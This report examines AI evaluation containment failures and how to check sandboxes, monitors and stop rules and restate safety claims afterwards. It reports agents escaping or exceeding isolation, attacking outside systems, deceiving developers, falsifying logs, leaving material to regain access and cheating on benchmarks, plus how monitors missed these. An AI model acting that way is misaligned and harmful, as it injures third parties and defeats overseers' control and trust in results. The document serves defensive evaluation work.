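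Irregular said in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that internet access was "unintentionally made available" in "a few interactions" with its test environments. It stressed that no model had escaped from a sandbox or carried out a sophisticated attack. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, found this hard to reconcile with Anthropic's description of the "extensive lengths" to which Mythos 5 had gone. In August, Irregular would not say whether the problem had affected any other clients.

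Irregular gave a fuller explanation in September. According to a summary by CTech, an Israeli technology news site, all the disclosed cases came from a single scenario, which tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get at sensitive data in a company's database. Irregular's engineers had made up the company's name and failed to notice that it was also a real internet domain. In the vast majority of runs, the models stayed inside the simulated environment.

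This explanation fits OpenAI's case and the four Opus 4.7 runs, but not Anthropic's other two incidents, the software package and the scan of 9,000 targets. Anthropic's account of those two doesn't mention a coincidence of names, and Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. Anthropic and Irregular may be using the word "scenario" differently, for instance if Irregular counts several exercises built on one environment as a single scenario, but neither has publicly reconciled the accounts. All the cases clearly involved an internet connection that should not have been there.

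The Record found a similar problem within Irregular's text. The company argued that the cases were "not materially separate incidents" because they came from one scenario, but two paragraphs later it linked internet access to many incidents at multiple organisations. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said "Both cannot be true" and pointed out that incidents with the same root cause are still separate incidents.

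The number of results a developer has to recheck depends on which account is right. If the fault was confined to one scenario, the developer can check that scenario's runs and keep the other results from Irregular. If machines in other scenarios were online too, every result from Irregular is in doubt until someone has examined the network records. Anthropic's account is the more detailed of the two and points to the wider problem, so a cautious reviewer would start by assuming that other scenarios were affected.

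### Internet access that the evaluators intended

In the 122 runs in the AISI case, the models were meant to have internet access, as a real attacker would. AISI had assumed the models would use it only for purposes the exercise allowed.

That assumption about scope failed when Mythos 5, according to The Record, created fake online identities, planted malicious code in a real software project and sent deceptive emails to real developers. The people it attacked had not agreed to take part and could not have known they were dealing with a model under test. Willison notes that OpenAI's post of 4 August covers the AISI tests as well as those at Irregular, so the problem affected more than one developer's models.

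AISI itself disclosed the case in early August. It also reported that agents in its tests had communicated through improvised message boards. Wijk and colleagues cite this report as a sign that the behaviour is not limited to OpenAI's models. Messages between runs would also undermine the assumption that runs are separate, even though each agent was allowed to be online.

Ordinary network records are of limited use in a case like this. Any outside connection from a supposedly sealed sandbox is evidence of a fault, but when agents may go online, a visit to a software project's website looks the same in the traffic log whether the agent is reading the documentation or preparing an attack. Evaluators have to look at what the agent did there, which takes longer and requires more judgement. They also need to have written down in advance which outside actions were permitted, or they may struggle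 to tell whether the model exceeded its instructions or the instructions were too loose.

### A leak after the repairs

By September, OpenAI had restricted outgoing connections from its research systems and moved high-risk work into stronger sandboxes. But on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past one of the network restrictions and put questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026). The company then said it would pause other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) instead links the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. Neither account makes clear how much the September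 bypass contributed to the decision.

Although this leak was minor compared with the attack on Hugging Face, asking another AI system for help is about as direct a breach of the "no outside help" assumption as possible, and it happened after a determined effort to prevent such breaches. The July intrusion had also followed a repair. Both times, OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, and an agent found another. Two cases are not enough to estimate how often this will happen, but they show that fixing a known flaw is weak evidence that the next run will be isolated.

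More disclosures may follow. OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in late September, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. These are not necessarily all containment failures, since companies often use "incident" for anything that needs investigating, including false alarms. But the number suggests that the public cases are those that companies have finished investigating or that a victim noticed.

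### Three kinds of failure

The incidents fall into three kinds, according to what stood between the model and the outside world. In the first, the model defeated barriers that the evaluators had set up, which is evidence of hacking ability whatever the model scored on its assigned task. In the second, the evaluators believed they had isolated the model but had left a connection open. Going online took no skill, although what the model did afterwards may have. In the third, the evaluators allowed access and the model misused it, which is evidence about the model's conduct, or about how clearly the evaluators had set the limits.

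One incident can involve more than one kind of failure, so the table sorts each case by its main one. In May, OpenAI gave some agents controlled web access for a training task, and they misused it by writing to Hugging Face with other people's exposed credentials. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion, in which agents had to get past the barriers first.

| Kind of failure | Case | Assumption that failed | What followed |
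|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation defeated by the model | OpenAI's ExploitGym runs, July | Agents were offline and separate from one another, and staff would detect and stop an escape | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, and agents also compromised OpenAI's research systems |
| Isolation defeated by the model | OpenAI training run, 20 September | The strengthened network restrictions would hold | An agent consulted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run |
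| Isolation never in place | Anthropic's tests at Irregular, from April | The machines had no internet access, as the prompt stated | Six runs broke into three organisations |
| Isolation never in place | OpenAI's test at Irregular | The environment was offline and the target was fictional | A model attacked a real website |
| Isolation never in place | Meta's and Google's tests at Irregular | The environment was offline | Models breached outside systems |
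| Access permitted but misused | AISI's 122 runs | Agents would use the internet only within the limits of the exercise | A model deceived real developers and planted malicious code in a real project |

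## Checking containment before, during and after a test

A safety case can cite containment as a fact only for runs that someone has checked. An old review of the sandbox's design is not enough, because staff keep changing settings, software and services. OpenAI warns that gaps can appear when several unrelated changes combine over days or weeks. M's developer therefore needs evidence about containment during the 100 runs behind M's score.

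### Before the run

Evaluators first list every service the environment can reach, and everything those services can reach. The agents in OpenAI's July tests had no direct internet access, but OpenAI concluded that this is not enough when agents can reach shared services, cloud systems or private network links that lead outside. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) also proposes checking the invented names of targets against real ones, which would probably have caught the match in Irregular's tests.

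Removing a service makes the boundary easier to check but the test less realistic. OpenAI eventually removed its package service from the research environment. Staff can instead install a fixed set of software in advance, but then the test no longer covers attacks that need other software. If nobody listed the services the sandbox can reach, the network records will contain addresses that the team can't explain.

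The next step is to attack the boundary from inside. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside evaluators to do this with the model they are about to test. The model first analyses the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, and it is told to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, the environment has no internet access, and ideally the exercise takes place inside a second sandbox.

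A few failed escape attempts are weak evidence that a sandbox is secure. After OpenAI rebuilt its package service on 6 July, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed, yet agents were online about 35 hours later. Three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to 63%. If M failed to escape in 300 supervised attempts, the upper bound would be about 1% per attempt. But a 1% risk per run gives a nearly two-in-three chance of at least one escape over 100 runs. To bring that chance below 5%, M would have to fail about 5,800 times in a row. The real risk may be lower, since a model told to escape presumably tries harder than one working on its task, or higher if M holds back when it detects supervision.

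Few evaluators can make that many attempts, so they also need monitoring during the runs. Even a smaller exercise delays the test, and Anthropic wants evaluators to verify the configuration again before every evaluation. If they skip this step, the first escape attempt in the log will be a real one, because the log starts with run 1.

When a third party hosts the test, the two organisations should agree in writing who is responsible for isolation. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access. Raftari proposes an authorisation record with named people in four roles:

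- a programme owner at the developer
- an environment owner at the evaluator
- a security lead, who checks containment and may stop the test
- an incident lead, who preserves evidence and coordinates notification.

The record also lists the approved targets, tools, credentials, network routes, time limit, computing budget and stop conditions. In a small team, one person can hold several roles. After its incidents, Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible default for any developer, because the developer has to defend the safety case no matter who owns the equipment. Agreeing on the record takes time, and the evaluator may have to reveal details of its systems. Without an agreed record, both organisations can hold transcripts that show an outside connection without either having reviewed them.

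Isolation should also match the ability being tested. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reserves the strictest safeguards for cyber tests and for work with Astra, a model OpenAI thought might have reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability. High-risk code must run in virtual machines behind two separate network controls, one at the sandbox and one around the wider cluster. This is slow to set up, and in mid-August many Astra workloads had yet to move to the new environments.

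Evaluators have to decide how strictly to isolate a model before they know how capable it is. They can start by assuming that it is at least as good at hacking as the strongest model tested so far, and relax the controls if the results justify it. Raftari would require extra approval for long reasoning times and large numbers of parallel agents, because both give a model more chances to find a way out. When evaluators ignore these differences, the configuration records show dangerous tests running on the same machines and with the same credentials as routine ones.

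Finally, evaluators check the task and its instructions. Anthropic asks them to confirm that each task is solvable in principle, because agents that can't complete a task often look for other routes. Dropping every task that no model has solved would reduce coverage, because a stronger model might solve some of them. Raftari would give agents a way to report that they are blocked or to request a review. If a run has neither safeguard, its transcript may show the agent failing many times and then probing its surroundings.

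Anthropic also wants boundaries phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). The instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that models attacked out-of-scope systems less than 1% as often with the software and instructions of its coding product, Codex, as with the lighter instructions it uses in research tests. But a model can ignore restrictive instructions, and they may hide abilities the test is meant to measure.

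### During the run

A monitor is more reliable if the model cannot influence it. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, recommends placing it outside the sandbox and sending it the model's actions and network activity through a one-way channel. The monitor never questions the model or writes anything the model can read, since a model that notices the monitor may behave differently. Separate controls then have to stop any dangerous action. Anthropic's classifier, by contrast, blocks an escape attempt before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. This protects outsiders better, but evaluators don't see what the model would have done next. Without an independent monitor, the model's own transcript may be the only record of what it did.

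OpenAI's new monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the whole sequence of actions. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it requires monitoring during all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations that involve tools.

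OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity. If the alert suggests a violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule makes pausing the default. On 27 June, staff correctly traced an alert to ExploitGym but let the run continue, whereas under the new rule a genuine alarm would lead to a pause. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 secrets from a cloud store and took full control of a machine in the research cluster. A pause half an hour after the alert would have come more than two hours before either event. However, both alerts came from an ordinary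 security tool, and OpenAI describes the rule as part of its new monitoring system, so the rule might not have applied to them.

OpenAI says the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is based on a known incident and does not show how the system would handle an unfamiliar one. Even if the system works as planned, up to an hour could pass between detection and a pause. On 11 July, Hugging Face's production systems exposed internal configuration data three minutes after an agent uploaded a file, and live credentials were on the message board within half an hour. A pause can shorten an intrusion, but only an automatic block can prevent harm that happens this quickly. OpenAI is still building a system to end evaluations when nobody answers a page.

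Evaluators should write the stop rules before the test, when they have no promising run to protect. Lu would let a run continue after the model escapes an inner sandbox, as long as an outer boundary still contains it. The run has to stop if it could affect real systems or people, exceeds the agreed limits or becomes too hard to monitor. Raftari proposes two thresholds, one that pauses a run for independent review and a higher one that ends all related runs. Both thresholds need testing beforehand for false alarms and missed events.

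Stopping runs early reduces coverage only slightly. If operators stopped 14 of M's 100 runs, about the highest rate of attempted cheating that AISI found, the upper bound on M's success rate would rise from 3% to 3.4%. They should report the stopped runs separately, because counting them as failures would make M look less capable than it may be.

The authorisation record also has to name the person who can stop a test, and that person needs enough information and time to decide, and a control that works. Raftari suggests slipping forbidden requests into the approval queue to measure how often reviewers reject them. A sign of a weak stop process is an alert, sometimes with a reassuring comment, followed by hours of further activity.

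Stopping the agent may not stop everything it started. Lu recommends recording all tasks an agent schedules or delegates, cancelling them together and having an independent verifier check that nothing is still running. If the records are incomplete, operators may have to shut down unrelated work as well. Activity after the recorded stop time is a sign that the shutdown was incomplete. Operators also need to look for anything the agent left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left in shared storage.

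### After the run

Evaluators need to keep the configuration, which shows what boundary the operators set; the network records, which show what crossed it; and the transcripts, which help explain why. They should store all three where the model cannot reach them. OpenAI reports that it observed agents trying to falsify their logs, but that none of these attempts changed the records its graders and monitors use.

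The records also have to cover every run. Anthropic says it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. If six runs out of many thousands contain a break-in, a random 1% sample has about a 6% chance of including any of them. Raftari recounts that even Anthropic's large search in July missed a fourth incident, from January, because it left out some sessions.

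A reviewer should first check that the number of runs started equals both the number of transcripts and the number of network records. A run with a score but no network record cannot support a claim about containment. Keeping and reviewing all these records takes storage and staff time, and they may contain working attacks or stolen passwords that need protection.

Someone other than the person who ran the test should then sign a specific statement, such as "no traffic went to an unapproved address in any of the 100 runs". Lu points out that verification confirms only the conditions checked. Anyone who signed "the sandbox was secure" would be claiming much more than the records can show.

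### Three published designs

| Design | Main idea | What it requires after a problem | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, July 2026 | Test every way out, restrict tools and credentials to approved targets, and give operators a stop rule | A planned pause, notification, containment and preservation of evidence | None for the protocol as a whole |
| Lu, nested containment | Keep an outer boundary in force while relaxing selected safeguards inside it | Verified shutdown, a checked configuration and a review of anything left behind | No test results reported |
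| Raftari, reauthorisation scheme | Allow a run only while its signed authorisation and claimed boundaries remain valid | Evidence that the cause has gone, and a supervised attack on the repaired boundary | Not yet validated |

The July protocol is the easiest to adopt, but it gives no criteria for restarting. Lu's design yields the most information about a model, because a run can continue after an inner safeguard fails. Containment then depends entirely on the outer boundary, so a developer that doubts its outer boundary should stop the run at the first escape. Raftari's scheme has the strictest conditions for restarting. It would have required OpenAI to prove, before restarting on 7 July, that it had removed the cause of the problem as well as the known flaws.

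All three are proposals, though some of their parts have been studied separately. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* reviews seven families of defence and finds direct evidence of prevention for only one, using language models to red-team other models. It rates evaluation containment as research-stage because existing tests cover only particular kinds of escape under stated assumptions.

Raftari describes how to test the whole scheme. Some trials would use a sealed environment with planted weaknesses, and others would use one presented as offline but connected to a decoy network. Researchers would add the controls one at a time and measure escapes, detection time and false stops. If ordinary controls did as well at lower cost, that would count against the scheme. M's evaluator could use a decoy network now to measure how many staged escapes its monitor catches.

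### What the developers changed before resuming

Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. After the incidents, it paused external cyber tests of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. It resumed internal tests once it had deployed the new classifier, moved high-risk sandboxes to stronger isolation and searched recent transcripts. The search found no model that had broken through the sandbox's boundary. Models had used configuration mistakes, but none of these led to a compromise of outside systems. Anthropic was still fixing the mistakes when it announced the restart.

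External tests resumed under the new practices for outside evaluators, which make a sealed sandbox the default. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic and the evaluator decide together whether they can monitor it reliably enough. Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By the end of August, most of this training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier. In a later assessment, Anthropic said its earlier audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Its pre-release tests now include a deliberately misconfigured hacking task with no permitted solution.

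OpenAI blocked ExploitGym entirely on 20 July and initially denied all outgoing connections from the affected research environment. It then reviewed each workload separately and set conditions on the environment, network, prompts, monitoring and review. Even lower-risk cyber tests did not restart automatically. It is hard to list every running workload during a clean-up. By 23 July, staff had reported that all workloads on the research model's family were shut down, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

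OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company presented them as part of a broader tightening of standards. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was keeping its largest planned training run on hold until smaller runs produced more evidence that its safeguards worked and its models behaved as intended.

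Neither company's announcement gives a pass mark, such as how many escape attempts had to fail or how many staged escapes the monitors had to catch. Outsiders can see which controls the companies added, but not how strong the evidence was when tests resumed. The September leak at OpenAI is a reason to want those numbers.

When OpenAI published its technical report in August, it was also still developing parts of its plan: automated attacks on its own environments, a tool to stop evaluations across the company, and a framework for deciding which behaviours staff must escalate. A safety case should not cite these as existing controls without newer evidence.

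### Whether the layers are independent

Suppose M's sandbox has three layers, each with a 5% chance of failing during the test. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in 8,000. Now suppose the same password controls all three layers, and there is a 1% chance that M obtains it. The chance that all three fail rises to about 1%, roughly 80 times higher, even though the sandbox still has three layers.

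Raftari allows developers to multiply the reliabilities of layers only when the layers' failures are approximately independent. Otherwise, they can give the whole boundary the rating of its weakest layer. Even that rating is too high if one event can weaken every layer at once.

OpenAI's environment had several such weak points, including the package service and the shared credential that many workloads used for it. The 956 secrets that agents read on 19 July included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An agent might have been able to use these to interfere with the system meant to detect it. OpenAI now calls for multiple independent controls, and its new design assumes that a whole cluster may be compromised.

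A shared supplier can have the same effect. Irregular hosted tests for four developers, so two clean results from its machines would not have been independent evidence that those machines were isolated. Similarly, Lu warns that monitors using different models may still rely on the same wrong information, so their agreement doesn't establish safety.

To check for independence, reviewers can list the credentials, services, administrators and suppliers behind each layer and look for any that appear more than once. They can then give a test agent control of one layer and see whether the others still hold. Separate accounts, teams and suppliers cost money and slow down repairs, so a developer may reasonably keep some shared parts. The safety case should name those parts and count the layers that depend on the same part as one layer.

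### A containment record for model M

This example puts the checks on one page, with invented figures. M started 103 runs, and operators stopped three of them.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Model and test** | Exact saved version of M; practice network attack; 100 complete runs |
| **Claims supported** | Claim 7, and the parts of claims 3 to 6 that depend on isolation |
| **Responsibility** | The evaluator's environment owner isolates the test. The developer's security lead checks the isolation and may stop any run. Both signed before run 1. |
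| **Reachable services** | Model connection, fixed package store, scorer, and separate storage for each run. Staff found no route from any of them to the internet. |
| **Strength of isolation** | Virtual machine and two network controls. Staff assumed M could hack as well as the strongest model tested so far. |
| **Shared parts** | All runs read from one package store but cannot write to it. The network controls and monitor use separate credentials and administrators. |
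| **Boundary test** | M failed to escape in 300 supervised attempts. Upper bound: about 1% per attempt. |
| **Task and briefing** | A skilled tester solved the task. The prompt lists the targets and tells M not to access anything else. |
| **Monitoring** | The monitor caught 46 of 50 staged escapes (92%). |
| **Stop rules** | Any attempt to cross the boundary ends the run. An alert that staff cannot dismiss within 30 minutes pauses all runs. |
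| **Alerts** | M probed the boundary in three runs, which operators stopped. The network records show no outside traffic. The score excludes these runs. |
| **Records kept** | Configuration, network records and transcripts for all 103 runs, in storage M cannot reach |
| **Known limits** | The staged escapes may not resemble a method that M invents. |
| **Sign-off** | "We found no crossing of the boundary in any of the 103 runs." Name, role and date of an independent reviewer. |
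| **Reopen if** | Someone finds a flaw in a listed service, an unrecorded change to the configuration, or a leak from another test in the same environment |

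## Finding the claims a failure affects and restating them

Suppose an engineer finds a leak three months after M's test. M's containment record lists a package store with no route to the internet, but an unrecorded change gave the store a route after M's 60th complete run. M could have had outside help in the last 40 runs, and so could any other model that used the same store. The developer's claims may therefore no longer hold, even though M never took control of the practice network.

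The developer should work through the problem in this order:

1. Suspend reliance on every claim that the leak might affect.
2. Fix the period and the environments that the leak covers.
3. Sort the runs into sound, contaminated and unknown.
4. Trace each run to the claims it supports.
5. Keep, narrow, withdraw or reverse each claim.

Sorting comes before tracing so that the people who judge the runs don't know which verdict would save a published claim.

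### Suspending claims and fixing the limits of the failure

When a developer suspends a claim, nobody may use it to support a new decision until the review ends. The claim may still turn out to be true. Stopping the tests is a separate measure, and both OpenAI and Anthropic did that first. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym and removed it from its index of evaluations, which prevented new unreliable scores but did not correct old ones. M's developer would also mark the claim as under review in the safety case and alert anyone about to approve a release based on it.

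A suspension can last a long time. Anthropic identified its first three incidents within a day of starting to look, but did not publish a full assessment of them until September. A developer could limit the delay by setting a date on which a suspended claim lapses unless someone has shown that it holds.

The affected period starts when the containment assumption could first have failed, which may be long before anyone noticed. For OpenAI's July incident, the period goes back at least to May, when agents first got online through the package service. OpenAI was training the research model at the time, so a review that began with the July test would miss whatever the model learned from the open route.

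The list of environments has to include every environment connected to the one that leaked. In July, an agent replaced a trusted component of another benchmark, CyberGym, with a version it controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any other test loaded the replacement. If one had, its score could have been wrong even if its own sandbox had never leaked.

Anthropic's July search missed a set of runs with internet access, which staff found in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic later disclosed that these runs included the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so the affected period began about three months earlier than first thought.

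The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Finding the known incidents again is evidence that the search could detect break-ins of that kind, but the result is weaker evidence about kinds that nobody has seen.

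M's developer can avoid the first mistake by starting from the configuration history instead of the transcripts it happens to have. That history casts doubt on 40 of M's runs. It also shows that the developer used the same store to test the stronger reference model, whose success on the practice network supports claim 3 (that a model able to take over a real company network could take over the practice one).

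### Sorting the runs

A run is sound if the records are good enough to show that no outside information or help reached the model, contaminated if they show that some did, and unknown if they show neither.

In M's case, the network records covered traffic between the sandbox and the store, but not between the store and the internet. The store's logs survive for 30 of the 40 runs in question. They show that M fetched outside material in five of those runs and none in the other 25. Including the 60 runs from before the change, 85 of the 100 runs are sound, five are contaminated, and the ten without logs are unknown.

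The developer can describe what went wrong in a contaminated run using the taxonomy that Angulo and colleagues published in August 2026. Its five types are defined by how information about the answer reaches the model.

| Type | How the information arrives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item was in the training data | The task and its solution were already online |
| Derivative | The source material for the item was in the training data | The task comes from a published report of a software flaw |
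| Temporal | Training included the outcome that the item asks the model to predict | A forecasting question about an event that has already happened |
| Distributional | The training data contained many items with the same pattern | The model fails when evaluators change the names and numbers |
| Acquired | The model obtained the answer during the test | The model finds the solution on a website |

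Keeping a test private prevents only direct contamination. A sandbox failure causes acquired contamination, and can cause direct contamination later if private test material leaks and a future model trains on it.

Angulo and colleagues divide the acquired type into three levels. At 5a, the answer is already somewhere in the test environment. At 5b, the model retrieves it from the open web, and at 5c, the model has to defeat the isolation to reach it. M's five contaminated runs belong at 5b if M only used the open route to look up answers. OpenAI's July case is the taxonomy's only example of 5c, so it shows that a model can defeat the isolation to reach an answer, but not how often this happens.

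The evaluator gives each type a status: controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. Acquired contamination is controlled only if every applicable level is, and 5c counts as controlled only if someone monitored the boundary. In one of the paper's sample records, the evaluators switched off the network and reviewed the transcripts but did not monitor the boundary. The record lists acquired contamination as "controlled", but under the rule it is "unknown".

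These statuses describe the precautions, so they don't directly determine which runs are sound. M's route to the internet was uncontrolled in all 40 later runs, but M used it in only some of them. The 25 runs with clean store logs can count as sound if the logs are complete.

An "unknown" should come with a reason. Angulo and colleagues suggest three: nobody could verify the matter, nobody checked, or someone is withholding the information. If the logs for M's ten unknown runs no longer exist, the developer can do little except repeat the runs. But if the evaluator still has the logs and nobody has read them, a regulator can reasonably insist that someone does.

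Sorting the runs takes judgement. When the paper's two coders independently checked whether documents reported controls on acquired contamination, they agreed on only 55% of them. After a clarification, most of the remaining disagreements were about whether the type applied at all. Angulo and colleagues responded by writing the rule about levels, which they have not yet tested. M's developer should therefore have two people sort the runs separately and report how often they disagreed.

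The taxonomy doesn't cover faults that involve no information about the answer, such as M borrowing extra computing power or tampering with the scorer. These faults would make the score just as unreliable, so the developer needs separate labels for those runs.

The sorters should also look at network records before reading the model's reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors that rely on written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident. The model repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, which led the monitors to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

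### Tracing each run to its claims

The leak could give rise to each of the three kinds of defeater:

- **Against the claim.** M may have used the open route to take over a real company's network unaided.
- **Against the evidence.** M may have spent its computing budget reading websites instead of attacking.
- **Against the inference.** The reference model may have found the solution online, in which case its success no longer supports claim 3.

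The developer has to give up a false claim, but can replace bad evidence by repeating M's runs. Repeating those runs would not repair the inference, because the problem lies with the reference model's result. The developer would have to repeat the reference model's runs or find other evidence that the practice network is a fair test.

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) report in *Defeater Cards* that safety engineers often record defeaters inconsistently and leave out the reasoning. They reviewed 46 papers and designed a standard form, the defeater card, which covers what the defeater is, why it matters, who assessed it, when and where it applies, and how the developer will handle it. In one example, a drone's safety case assumes that combining several sensors improves hazard detection. The defeater is that badly calibrated sensors can reinforce one another's errors. The card also lists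 the proposed fix as unavailable on some aircraft and the defeater as open.

A card for M's leak could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Status** | Open |
| **Defeater** | The package store had a route to the internet from run 61 onwards |
| **Source** | An engineer found an unrecorded configuration change during maintenance |
| **Claims affected** | 7 (valid runs), 6 (result), 3 (proxy task) and therefore 1 (inability) |
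| **Type** | Evidence for claims 6 and 7; inference for claim 1, through claim 3 |
| **Why it matters** | M and the reference model may have had outside help |
| **Assumption behind this assessment** | The surviving store logs are complete |
| **Assessed by** | Two reviewers who did not run the test, one of them a network engineer |
| **Where it applies** | Every test that used the store after the change |
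| **Response** | Exclude 15 of M's runs; repeat the reference model's runs in a repaired environment |
| **Remaining risk** | M may have used the store in a way that its logs do not record |

The "claims affected" field takes the most work, because a defeater can affect more than one claim. Gohar and colleagues advise starting with the claim it challenges directly and then checking what depends on that claim. Here, someone who stopped at claim 7 would exclude M's bad runs but miss the problem with the reference model.

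Gohar and colleagues have demonstrated the cards on two systems and leave user studies for later. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer lists trivial defeaters and omits serious ones to make a case look well examined. For example, M's developer could file a dozen cards about minor logging faults and none about the reference model. To guard against this, a reviewer can separately list the services that leaked and the claims that relied on them, then check that a card covers each item.

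### Keep, narrow, withdraw or reverse

The developer can now decide what to do with each claim.

| Decision | When it applies | Example from M's case |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep** | Sound evidence supports the claim as strongly as before | Claim 2, the risk model, which experts wrote without running M |
| **Narrow** | Sound evidence supports a weaker or more limited claim | Claim 6 now covers 85 runs instead of 100 |
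| **Withdraw** | The remaining evidence is too weak to support the claim or its opposite | Claim 3, if its only support was the reference model's success and nobody can tell whether that model had help |
| **Reverse** | The evidence now supports the opposite | The sign-off that staff found no crossing of the boundary, since the logs show that M crossed it in five runs |

Excluding 15 runs raises the upper bound on M's success rate from 3% to 3.5%. If the store's logs later proved unreliable, the developer could rely on only the first 60 runs, and the bound would be 4.9%. These changes are small, so a developer that restated only the bound would make the leak seem unimportant. Losing claim 3 is much more serious, because without it M's failures on the practice network are weak evidence of what M could do to a real company.

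The developer could still publish the claim that M never took control of the practice network in 85 sound runs under the conditions tested. It should withdraw the broader claim that M cannot carry out a network attack until it has repeated the reference model's runs. The broader claim may well be true, so the developer should not claim instead that M can carry out such an attack.

### Example 1: a score that depends on the counting rule

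Restating a score is harder when the model succeeded in some of the contaminated runs. Suppose the developer also ran M once on each of 900 hacking tasks in a benchmark, recorded 300 as solved, and later found that 60 of those solutions came from contaminated runs. The developer wants to claim that M solves under 30% of the tasks.

| Treatment of the 60 contaminated successes | Calculation | Score |
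|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 240 ÷ 900 | 26.7% |
| Drop them | 240 ÷ 840 | 28.6% |
| Keep them as successes | 300 ÷ 900 | 33.3% |

The claim holds under two of the rules and fails under the third. It also fails on the original record, so the developer can make the claim only because it found contamination. A reviewer should keep this incentive to find contamination in mind when checking how the developer sorted the runs.

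The cautious rule depends on what the developer wants to prove. If the claim is that M is too weak to be dangerous, the cautious rule is to count the 60 shortcut solutions as successes, since M might have solved those tasks even without the shortcut. The developer then cannot say that M solves "under 30%" of the tasks. If the claim is to a customer that M is good at finding flaws, the cautious rule is to count the 60 as failures, and the developer can safely say that M solves at least a quarter of the tasks.

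Dropping the contaminated runs biases the score if models cheat more on hard tasks. OpenAI's July runs suggest that they do, since agents on the message board mostly discussed tasks that no model had solved. Suppose M could not have solved any of the 60 tasks without cheating. Its true score would then be 26.7%, but dropping those tasks would give 28.6% because the remaining ones are easier on average.

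The developer also has to treat contaminated failures the same way as contaminated successes. Suppose M looked up outside material in another 50 runs and failed anyway. If the developer drops all 110 contaminated runs, the score is 240 out of 790, or 30.4%. If it dropped only the 60 contaminated successes, it would report 28.6% and keep its claim.

The best remedy is usually to repeat the affected runs in a repaired environment. Anthropic did this for a BrowseComp score in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find hard-to-locate information on the web, and an improved check flagged 11 cases in which the model had reached the answer by an unintended route. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still got five of them right. The published multi-agent score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. Counting all 11 as failures would have understated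 the model's ability, because it could solve some of them without the leaks.

If M's developer repeated the 60 runs, the claim would still hold if M solved at most 29 of them. The developer should commit to that test before seeing the results and repeat the contaminated failures as well. Otherwise, the second round could only lower M's number of successes.

### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

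METR (2026) faced the same choice when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, before the Hugging Face incident. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how many hours a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated in more runs than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

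| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the 11.3-hour figure roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The 270-hour figure is nearly seven working weeks. A buyer comparing models could therefore rank Sol very differently depending on which rule is used.

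Discarding the runs caused a bigger problem here than in M's example because it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model. Without that data, the interval extended to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement.

METR nevertheless kept its main conclusion that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It therefore judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research or reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It supported this with other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress.

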